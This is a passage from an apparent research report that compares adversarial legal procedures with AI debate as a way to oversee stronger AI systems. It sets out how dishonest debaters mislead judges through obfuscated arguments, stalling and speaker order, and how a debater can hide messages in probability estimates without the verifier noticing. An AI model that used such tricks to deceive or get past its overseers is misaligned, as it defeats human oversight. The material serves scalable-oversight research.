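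Another problem arises if A's advocate finds evidence early. B's advocate can then at best restore the status quo, and will stop searching unless that also earns a reward. But rewarding the status quo lets an advocate earn something by doing nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that the employer can avoid this by having the advocates search in turn, because the second advocate's reward can then depend on what the first one found. With the same numbers, B's advocate would earn 25 for restoring the status quo if A's advocate had found evidence, and 25 for winning B if not. Either way the expected reward is 10, which just covers the search. Taking turns means a slower decision or less searching. A critic who replies to a proposer also goes second, so a designer could base the critic's reward on the strength of the proposer's case.

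### Naive juries and selected evidence

Advocates show the evidence that suits them, and a jury may not allow for this. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models jurors who start with biased beliefs and treat the evidence as a random sample, although each side has selected it. These jurors still reach the decision they would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

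When each side shows a jury only its most favourable evidence, the two biases offset each other only if the sides search about equally hard. Suppose the plaintiff's true loss is 100, and any expert's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. Each side commissions ten estimates and presents the one that most helps its case. The plaintiff's figure averages about 115 and the defendant's about 85, so a jury that splits the difference awards 100 on average. If the plaintiff can afford a hundred estimates while the defendant still commissions ten, the plaintiff's figure averages about 125 and the average award rises to about 105.

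Even then, most of the work goes to waste because the jury sees only two of the twenty estimates. The award has a standard deviation of about 4.1, compared with 2.2 if a neutral investigator averaged all twenty. If each side commissioned a hundred estimates, the standard deviation would fall to 3.0 for the jury and 0.7 for the investigator. By the joint-effort test, the extra effort is informative under both procedures, but the jury gets much less from it.

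Opposed parties can produce a more accurate result than an investigator. If the errors were spread evenly between two fixed limits, the midpoint of the two extreme figures would be more accurate than the average of all the estimates. The parties may also know more than any investigator could find out. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' superior information against the investigator's neutrality and find that neither procedure is always better.

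### What a judge can learn from silence

Lawyers call a procedure adversarial when the parties gather and present the evidence, and inquisitorial when the judge leads the investigation. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1996) compared an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who hears two opposed parties. The adversarial procedure was strictly better, even though Shin assumed that the investigating arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties. Shin attributes this to increasing returns from improving an interested party's information, which do not occur when the arbitrator's own information improves.

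An example much simpler than Shin's model shows the idea. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the claimant can prove it 90% of the time. If it is false, the respondent can prove that 30% of the time. A judge who knows these figures can work out that neither side offers proof for 10% of true claims and 70% of false ones. When there is no proof, the odds are therefore seven to one that the claim is false, so the judge rules against the claimant. In legal terms, the claimant bears the burden of proof. The judge is right in 95% of all cases. An investigating judge who finds proof 60% of the time (the average of 90% and 30%) and otherwise guesses is right in only 80%.

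The whole gain comes from the parties' unequal knowledge. If each party could prove its case 60% of the time, silence would favour neither side, and the adversarial judge would also be right 80% of the time. The gain also disappears if the judge infers nothing from silence and tosses a coin instead.

Real decision makers may do something close to that. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that subjects in laboratory disputes where the decisive facts never came out didn't reason as Shin had supposed. Adversarial decision makers were more likely than inquisitorial ones to split the stake equally, and the inquisitorial decisions were also more accurate in these disputes. People in disclosure experiments make a related mistake by trusting silent senders too much. Senders of middling quality also hide evidence they would gain by showing, so full unravelling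 doesn't occur. A defence of competitive oversight that relies on how the judge interprets silence therefore needs to be tested directly with that judge.

### When rivals prefer to reveal less

Competition can also reduce the information that parties reveal, even if everything they reveal is true. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company either publishes a test that shows every patient whether its drug will work well for them, or publishes nothing.

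| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes its test |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25% each | Company 1: 40%, Company 2: 20% |
| Company 1 publishes its test | Company 1: 20%, Company 2: 40% | 34% each |

The percentages are shares of all patients. Publishing attracts some of the cautious patients, but most of the others learn from it that the drug won't work for them, and they go to the rival. Each company therefore sells more by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does. If the companies merged into a monopoly, patients would know more, because the merged company would publish both tests to reach 68% of patients instead of 50%.

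The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each would then like to publish the other's results, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if any sender, acting alone, can add whatever information the senders could jointly provide, regardless of what the others have done. They prove that this condition is exactly what guarantees that competition never produces a less informative outcome than collusion, whatever the senders want. (The guarantee covers equilibria in which senders don't randomise. It also allows outcomes that are informative about different things, so that neither outcome is better overall.)

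The theorem assumes that producing evidence takes no money or effort, that the results are public and that all senders act at the same time. If senders take turns, one may keep quiet for fear of provoking a damaging reply. The theorem also assumes that the receiver can process everything without effort, so nobody can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. An AI judge reading a long transcript may fall far short of this. Unequal access is another difficulty, because a critic who can read only a proposer's final report can't reveal a failed experiment that the report leaves out.

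Rivals may also coordinate. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that relying on a single sender always leads to wasteful attempts at persuasion, and that a decision maker can avoid them by privately consulting several senders. This works only if the senders cannot agree on a story beforehand. Managers who compare notes before reporting to their chief executive may coordinate even though none can make a binding promise.

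### Tullock's attack on the adversarial trial

Gordon Tullock, who devised the contest model, thought the adversarial trial was a bad way to find the truth. Zywicki sets out Tullock's argument and the replies to it in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. Tullock imagined an American case in which each side provides 45% of the resources and the government 10%. The side in the wrong tries to mislead the court, so 55% of the resources go towards the correct result and 45% against it. In a European inquisitorial court, he supposed, the government provides 90% and each party 5%, so 95% go towards the correct result.

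He concluded that the inquisitorial court would make fewer mistakes and cost less. He compared adversarial litigation to an arms race, in which each side's spending mostly offsets the other's, and expected the total cost to approach the amount in dispute. In this report's terms, he thought the parties' effort was mainly cancelling effort, with some misleading effort.

Tullock made up the percentages to illustrate the argument and acknowledged that he had no data on which courts made more mistakes. The calculation also sorts spending by the spender's purpose instead of its effect on the verdict. A party in the wrong may expose a real weakness in the opponent's case, and an honest judge may spend months following a bad lead.

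Zywicki's main reply is that someone first has to discover the truth. A judge who controls the investigation has a monopoly on fact-finding, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the judge searched hard enough. The judge saves time by stopping early, while the parties and the public suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Lawyers have stronger reasons to keep looking, because their reputations depend on winning. A losing party can also put overlooked evidence on the record for an appeal court, whereas an investigating judge may leave it out.

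But more evidence is useful only if it could change the outcome. Zywicki notes that the key witnesses and arguments usually emerge early, so much of the later work may not affect the verdict. He thinks adversarial trials clearly cost more to run, but that it is unclear whether they are more accurate. He thinks supporters of the adversarial system should have to show that it prevents enough mistakes to justify the extra cost, and he doubts they have.

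Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, instead present a model in which the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state can decide how much to spend on the investigation, while adversarial spending depends on how rich the parties are.

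### How much of the investigation to give the judge

A court doesn't have to choose one procedure or the other. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats the judge's role as a matter of degree. Let *s* be the weight that the verdict gives to the judge's own findings, from 0 in a purely adversarial trial to 1 in a purely inquisitorial one. The parties' evidence carries the remaining weight, 1 − *s*, and each party's share of that part of the award equals its share of their combined effort. If V is the value that the parties could win through their own evidence, two equal litigants together spend

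(1 − *s*)V/2.

With V = 100, the parties spend a total of 50 when the judge is passive and 20 when the judge's findings carry 60% of the weight. The first figure is the same as in the ordinary contest with r = 1, and extra claimants raise the total at the same rate as extra competitors do in that contest. The parties also spend less when the judge scrutinizes their evidence more strictly, because the judge is more likely to discard it.

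Parisi looks for the value of *s* that maximises the benefit of accurate decisions minus the costs to the parties and the court. The best value probably lies between the two extremes. It is higher when more claimants compete for the same award, when litigation is expensive for the parties, or when the court is good at finding and assessing evidence. It is lower when the judge already examines the parties' evidence strictly. It may also be lower in prominent cases, where mistakes do more harm, if the parties' evidence helps prevent those mistakes.

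Parisi assumes that the parties' evidence improves decisions, that the judge's own investigation makes that evidence more useful, and that the judge considers society's interests when choosing how hard to work. The model can therefore help us decide how much adversarial effort to allow once someone has established that such effort is informative, but it can't settle Tullock's doubt about whether it is.

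For an AI overseer, raising *s* could mean letting the judge run tests or look up sources instead of relying only on the debaters' arguments. If the judge is much weaker than the debaters, or can't investigate easily, a lower *s* is better in the model.

### Trials in the laboratory

Experimenters can measure accuracy directly because they know which side ought to win, which real courts usually don't. In 1972 Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether adversarial presentation counteracts a decision maker's initial bias. They found that this bias had less effect on verdicts when two people presented the facts than when one person did.

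Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures uncovered hidden facts. In their adversarial version, the two parties developed and presented all the evidence while a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation and the parties took part only as interested witnesses. The party who ought to lose, "Mr. Wrong", knew something that would discredit his own case.

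The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong had any idea of this information. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures when his opponent, "Mr. Right", also had a clue to it. This is probably because an opponent with a clue knows what to ask, while one without a clue has no advantage over the referee and has more reason to argue than to explore.

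Other experiments that Zywicki reviews show that adversarial lawyers are especially good at uncovering private information that is hard to find. This doesn't necessarily contradict Block, Parker and colleagues, whose results depended on how much the opponent knew about the private information. Lawyers with a weak case also tend to work harder than inquisitorial judges, who usually stop once they think they know enough to decide. For facts that were easier to discover, however, adversarial procedures didn't consistently produce more information than inquisitorial ones.

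A more recent experiment with 234 students in Lausanne measured spending, settlement and accuracy together. One player was a doctor, who could pay to be careful, and the other was a patient. Careless treatment caused harm worth 100 in 50% of cases, and careful treatment did so in 10%. If harm occurred, the two went to court, though in some rounds they could try to settle first. Both sides paid what they spent in court, win or lose. The experimenters added a head start to the spending of the side in the right, and the side with the higher total won. The head start represented the judge's own findings and was 20 in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one.

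| Two equal-sized stakes of 100, no settlement stage | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spending per litigant | 40 | 15 |
| Actual spending per litigant | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Predicted chance that the side in the right wins | 52% | 74.5% |
| Doctors who chose to be careful | 44.6% | 56.0% |

In the adversarial version, the two litigants together spent about 106 on a dispute worth 100. After failed settlement talks, they spent more, an average of 74.6 each, compared with 50.9 in the inquisitorial version. The failed talks may have made people more competitive, or the toughest negotiators may have been more likely to end up in court. Litigants settled more often under the adversarial procedure (51.0% of cases, compared with 43.5%), perhaps because a more expensive trial leaves more room for a deal. The difference in care was no longer statistically significant after controlling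 for the cost of care.

The inquisitorial version gave more accurate verdicts, although the adversarial one did better than predicted. But the head start always went to the side that was right, so the design assumed a judge whose own findings were never wrong. Spending in court also revealed no facts, so the experiment measured what litigation costs when the parties' effort can't inform the judge. Block, Parker and colleagues let the parties uncover facts, and there the adversarial procedure sometimes did better.

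### Conditions to check in a competitive scheme

An overseer can check the following conditions before relying on a contest between AI systems:

1. The judge rejects fabricated evidence. The overseer can insert false quotations or invented test results into an argument and count how often the judge accepts them.
2. Whatever the truth is, some competitor gains by revealing it. If one debater must defend answer A and the other answer B, neither gains by proving that the answer is C.
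3. Each competitor can show the judge anything that its rival might leave out. This requires access to the same documents, tools and records, and a similar budget for searching them.
4. The judge knows what evidence should exist and counts its absence against the side that should have it. The overseer can remove an expected piece of evidence and see whether the verdict changes.
5. Neither side can bury the other's evidence. Adding irrelevant material to the transcript should leave the judge's accuracy unchanged.
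6. The competitors can't gain by coordinating. A constant-sum reward prevents a joint gain within a single exchange, but a scheme in which both sides can win needs another safeguard.

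## Debate in theory: why lies should lose, and arguments too costly to refute

The designers of a contest between AI systems can choose its rules, whereas courts mostly inherit their procedures. Debate researchers have looked for rules that let a correct debater always win without doing much more work than a dishonest one.

### The 2018 proposal

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both systems learn by playing this zero-sum game against copies of themselves. After training, a user can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

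The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, a debater that opens with a falsehood should expect its opponent to expose it, so the truth is the best opening move. The researchers hope that in every equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details the other has missed.

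"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no reply, Bali wins. The judge may feel sure of the answer after each statement, so the debate stops only when one side gives up. The first debater can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

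A full comparison would cover beaches, weather, prices and every objection to each of those points. These arguments form a tree far too large for the judge to read, and a debate follows a single path through it. One exposed flaw can still decide the debate because each debater chooses the line of argument it expects to help it most. If the passport was the strongest objection to Bali and it fails, the judge can assume that the weaker objections would have failed too. This assumption depends on the debaters' skill. If the first debater overlooked a hurricane warning, the judge would send the traveller to Bali anyway.

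### What the comparison with complexity classes shows

Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can settle a question that would take too long for the judge to work through alone. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The debater must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has then done about twenty additions and one primality test, instead of a million tests.

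Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a "yes" answer that quickly, given suitable evidence. PSPACE contains every problem an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing perfectly in many board games with a limited number of moves.

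Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, this judge can answer questions in P. With one debater supplying evidence, it can answer questions in NP. With two debaters, the question becomes whether the first has a statement that survives every reply from the second. Each further exchange adds another statement that must survive every reply, and a polynomial number of exchanges is enough for any problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very few bits of the transcript. The number grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length only doubles it.

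These theorems assume that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies its algorithm without error. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorems establish that a weak judge doesn't by itself prevent accurate supervision of much stronger systems, but not that a tired person reading two fluent arguments about economic policy will pick the right one.

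### Distraction, stalling and short debates

In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to an image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this kind of game mathematically as a "feature debate".

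In a feature debate, the world is a list of features, and each argument reveals the true value of one of them. The judge hears N arguments from each side and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, but doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which features to reveal. A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is. Debaters can't lie about features in this model, so they can mislead the judge only with true statements.

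Suppose the question is whether all four safety sensors in a factory work. They do, but the judge starts out giving each sensor a 50% chance of working, and so all four a chance of about 6%. If each side has two arguments, the truthful debater can show that two sensors work, which raises the chance to 25%. Its opponent spends both turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the casing, and "no" wins. With four arguments each, the truthful debater could have proved its case. If one sensor had been broken, a single argument would have proved that the answer was "no". Kovařík and Carey show that N arguments per side are always enough if the answer depends on at most N features, but that the debate can end with the worst possible error if it depends on one more.

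Irving and colleagues' game could avoid this failure, because it lets a debater assert that all four sensors work and challenge its opponent to name a broken one. Such a broad claim commits the debater to something its opponent can later disprove. Kovařík and Carey leave these claims out of their simple model, though they think them critical to debate's chances of success.

Stalling works by raising problems that take longer to answer than to mention. Suppose a bridge is safe, but its records contain a report of a crack and three documents that together prove engineers repaired it. Once the dishonest debater reveals the crack, the judge stops believing the bridge is safe until the truthful debater has shown all three documents. In a debate with ten turns per side, four such accusations would take the dishonest debater four turns and require twelve in reply, so the truthful debater would run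 out of turns before answering them all.

A debater can also gain from speaking last if the judge's opinion swings with every statement. For example, a debate might be about whether an even number of twenty lamps are lit. All twenty are lit, but the judge thinks each lamp has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being lit, so it begins about 98% sure that the answer is yes, because zero is even. When a debater reveals one lit lamp, the judge becomes about 98% sure that the answer is no. A second lit lamp switches it back to yes. If each side has five such arguments, whoever speaks last wins. Because of this effect, Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of speakers. If the result changes much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

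The order of arguments doesn't matter when each is independent evidence, as when a buyer weighs unrelated points for and against a car. Each side then does best by presenting its strongest evidence. A short debate can still mislead the judge if the truth rests on many modest points. Suppose ten pieces of evidence each double the odds of the true answer, while three pieces each cut them to a quarter. Together, the evidence favours the truth by 16 to 1. The judge starts out 50% confident in the true answer and ends as follows:

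| Arguments per side | Judge's belief in the true answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 94% |

By the joint-effort test, lengthening this debate is misleading at first but becomes informative after the third argument, when the dishonest side has run out of evidence. A researcher who compared only one argument per side with three would wrongly conclude that longer debates are harmful.

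Limiting debaters to a few arguments reduces accuracy less when a few features largely determine the answer. Kovařík and Carey study a version in which each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. With 16 arguments per side, their bound on the error is one sixteenth of the most the answer could vary, and with 100 it is less than one thousandth.

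### One false step that nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, the opponent had to know which half of the range contained the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can happen when the opponent doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems that were too hard for the judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick. Some debaters, for example, used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent may question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. Obfuscated arguments still worked after all these changes.

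Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose both debaters have run such a test on 8,051 and know it isn't prime, but the dishonest one claims it is.

1. The dishonest debater splits its claim in two: 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 45, and none from 46 to 89. (Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90 here.)
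2. The honest debater knows that one of these subclaims is false and must choose which to challenge.
3. The dishonest debater splits the challenged range in two, and the honest debater chooses again.
4. When one number is left, the judge tries dividing 8,051 by it. Unless the number is 83, the division leaves a remainder and the dishonest debater wins.

The honest debater can find 83 because 8,051 is small. If the number were the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, the honest debater would have no practical way to find a factor. The dishonest debater wouldn't need to know one either, because it only has to keep splitting.

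Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this argument, but they found debaters could build less obvious ones for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies the answer, then defends each of these two statements in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, exactly one of the final steps is false, and each step is equally likely to be the false one.

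After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument has 1,024 final steps. The dishonest debater only has to produce the ten splits its opponent asks about, while the opponent must examine all 1,024 steps to be certain of finding the error. Each additional round adds one split for the dishonest debater and doubles its opponent's search. An honest debater that challenges at random wins about one debate in a thousand. This is an extreme case of a claim taking more effort to refute than to make, which favoured the lying side in the contest model even when refuting took only twice the effort.

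Many true arguments are long and depend on every step holding, so the judge can't solve the problem by rejecting all arguments of that form. In the physics debates, an honest argument could contain around thirty claims when less than half of it had been written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. An honest critic of a false argument and a dishonest critic of a true one can also both say that there is an error somewhere but they can't find it. An expert may know from long experience which argument to trust but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

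Barnes and Christiano concluded that the PSPACE result had made them too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can safely trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions that a debater can support with a complete written argument of manageable length, which a judge with the same limits can check using some random choices.

### Writing out the whole argument

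Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that limit and reduce the human work within it. In their simplest protocol with cross-examination, one debater writes out every step of its argument, the other names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because every step must be one that a person could judge, and the opponent can find the error by reading through the argument, which takes about as much work as writing it. The honest side can win with polynomial computing even against a liar with unlimited computing, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

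People often disagree on matters of judgement, so a second protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the first debater leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the flaw exists. If the opponent objects, the organisers ask human raters. The first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

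Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The protocol therefore requires that if the probability of every human judgement shifts slightly, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed is then proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. But with K = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million samples to settle one objection, so a practical version would have to offer much weaker guarantees.

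Both protocols also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately and that human judgement is right on average. The most serious restriction is that everything must be written down. A system that wrote a large program would have to document why each part works in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. The original proposal was attractive largely because the debaters could explore just a small part of an argument that was too long for anyone to write out.

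### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims, but the opponent no longer has to find the false one. Their first version, published in 2025, had an error in the main theorem, which they corrected in July 2026. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely the claims are to be true.

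1. The estimator has already given a probability p for the current claim. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The organisers draw a set of true and false values for the subclaims from those probabilities and work out whether they would make the current claim true (z = 1) or false (z = 0).
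5. The prover receives a reward proportional to z − p if it said "too low", p − z if it said "too high" and nothing if it said "about right". The estimator receives the opposite amount.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces z. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer.

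Suppose a claim is true but the estimator puts it at 30%, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's figures for the subclaims imply that the claim is 80% likely, the prover gains 0.5 on average, before scaling. The estimator can avoid this loss by understating the subclaims as well, but then it must defend a false figure in the next round. Eventually it either contradicts itself or reaches a claim that a human judges. The rewards grow from round to round so that an honest prover's gain from the final correction outweighs its earlier losses.

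Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can report that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, so the main claim has no chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover selects will be true nine times out of ten, as the estimator reported. The prover can earn money from the estimator only if it knows whether a reported probability is too high or too low, and its own obfuscation prevents it from knowing.

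An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. Overturning the majority would take errors in about a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is about 4. If a claim instead requires all of 99 steps to be correct, an error rate of 1 in 99 at each step can make the main answer wrong every time, so ρ is 99.

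The main theorem has two parts. If the prover answers every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, whatever the estimator does. If the prover uses any other strategy, some estimator can hold its average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. The prover therefore earns most by answering correctly, and in equilibrium, when it commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds, it is right on nearly all questions. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so individual debates can still reward a wrong answer.

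Without stability, the prover loses even with a true argument, because the protocol can't distinguish a true but delicate argument from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could handle mathematical steps separately, using computer-checked proofs.

The estimator also needs more computation than "comparable effort" suggests. The theorem's bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about 260,000 for six and about a billion for ten. The proof builds its estimator with a procedure that uses the correct answers at every step, so it shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but a developer without those answers can't use the procedure to produce one.

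### What happened when researchers trained it

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on a version of this protocol. The prover and the estimator both started from a Llama model with one billion parameters, and further runs used models with three and eight billion. The task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended an answer by splitting it into subclaims. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge in the last round.

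The estimator trained on every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the truth. The prover trained on every fifth batch to increase its reward. Neither improved steadily. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and in the runs with the smallest model its accuracy stayed near 60%. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, its probabilities were close to 50% at every level, although it was given the passage. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Its subclaims also drifted from the claims they were supposed to support.

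Guan and Hou connect these failures to the theorem's assumptions. The estimator was not well calibrated, the arguments were not stable, and neither side learned a good response to the other. The verdicts were also noisy, partly because subclaims that make little sense are hard to judge. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that larger models alone wouldn't remove it.

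The experiment can't separate those explanations. The models were far smaller than current leading systems, the debates were shallow, and the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 training steps. Guan and Hou list limited scale among the likely causes and say the results don't refute the framework. They also didn't test obfuscation, because the prover never argued well enough to hide an error. The result is best read as evidence that rewards that favour honesty in equilibrium gave these models too weak a training signal to learn from.

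### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a newer protocol in which the opponent doesn't estimate any probabilities of truth, the task that was difficult for the Llama estimator. The opponent looks only at the structure of the prover's argument, and either objects that the argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim at random for further debate.

Suppose the prover says that 66 of the 99 published studies support a claim. If most studies don't support it, at least 17 of those 66 must be false examples, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If the prover had counted only 50 supporting studies, a single false one could have overturned the majority, so the opponent would have objected and won at once. For arguments with other structures, a calculation based on the prover's stated answers gives the probability of picking each subclaim.

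A wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is again the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, it loses at least one debate in 64, so 300 repetitions would catch the error about 99% of the time. This bound holds for each question, not just on average. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each side's best choice whatever the other does, and the paper predicts that this will make training more stable. The prover still has to produce subclaims that support its main claim under a rule that both sides have agreed on. For ordinary language, someone would have to write a rule that recognises when subclaims support a claim, and the Llama provers' drifting subclaims suggest that satisfying it may be hard.

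The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgements only as answers to individual questions. Any protocol of this kind needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to check such an argument reliably. That is around 64 for the three-round majority argument, but around 8,000 for an argument in which each claim needs all twenty of its subclaims to be true. Fragile arguments therefore take many judgements to check under any protocol of this kind, and a better one would need to use information about how human judgements relate to one another.

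All these protocols need an opponent that can follow the prover's argument. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that two models may not be equally capable and that both may be untruthful. It develops proofs that need only one model and a verifier.

### Correct verdicts with something extra in them

A debater that has to be honest can still choose which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that many arguments may win the same debate, so a debater can pick the one that also serves a hidden aim. For instance, a debater correctly arguing that a bridge needs repairs could choose the examples that make one contractor look good.

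They demonstrate the problem in doubly-efficient debate, where the judge accepts a probability estimate if it is close enough to the truth. With K = 1, the tolerance is about 0.17 percentage points. A debater can shift each estimate up or down within that margin to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount conveyed grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift, while small shifts leave the chance of winning unchanged. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check whether runs of consecutive estimates lean persistently in one direction. This narrows the range of shifts a debater can make undetected, but it gives the verifier more work and doesn't rule out other ways of hiding a message.

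## Does debate make an untrained judge more accurate?

The theorems about debate assume a judge who follows the protocol without error. Real judges lose patience, miss points and go by first impressions, so researchers have measured how often people and ordinary language models pick the right side after seeing a debate. In the experiments described here, the debaters follow written instructions, and at most another model helps to choose or improve their drafts. Nobody trains the debaters or the judge on the results.

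### Early experiments with a hidden text, 2023–2024

The best-known early experiments used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions on which Guan and Hou later trained their models. Only the debaters could read the story, not the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them student debaters, argued and judged such questions. Each debate set the right answer against a wrong one, and the debaters could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies where a single debater argued for an assigned answer.

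When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilful debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. This is the joint-effort test with skill in place of effort, and it suggests that effort is informative, but the evidence is weak. The rise in debate accuracy from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with humans wasn't statistically significant, and GPT-4 had odd weaknesses. It kept repeating quotations it had already used, and as a consultant it lied so badly that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

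Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, came closer to a proper joint-effort test. They built 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness from four language models, using a second model to pick the best of several drafts or to criticise them. They had copies of the same debater argue against each other, so both sides improved together. The more persuasive the pair, the more often the judge was right. In consultancy, more persuasive drafts made the judge less accurate, because they helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. The table gives accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo argued, using the best of 16 drafts.

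| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |

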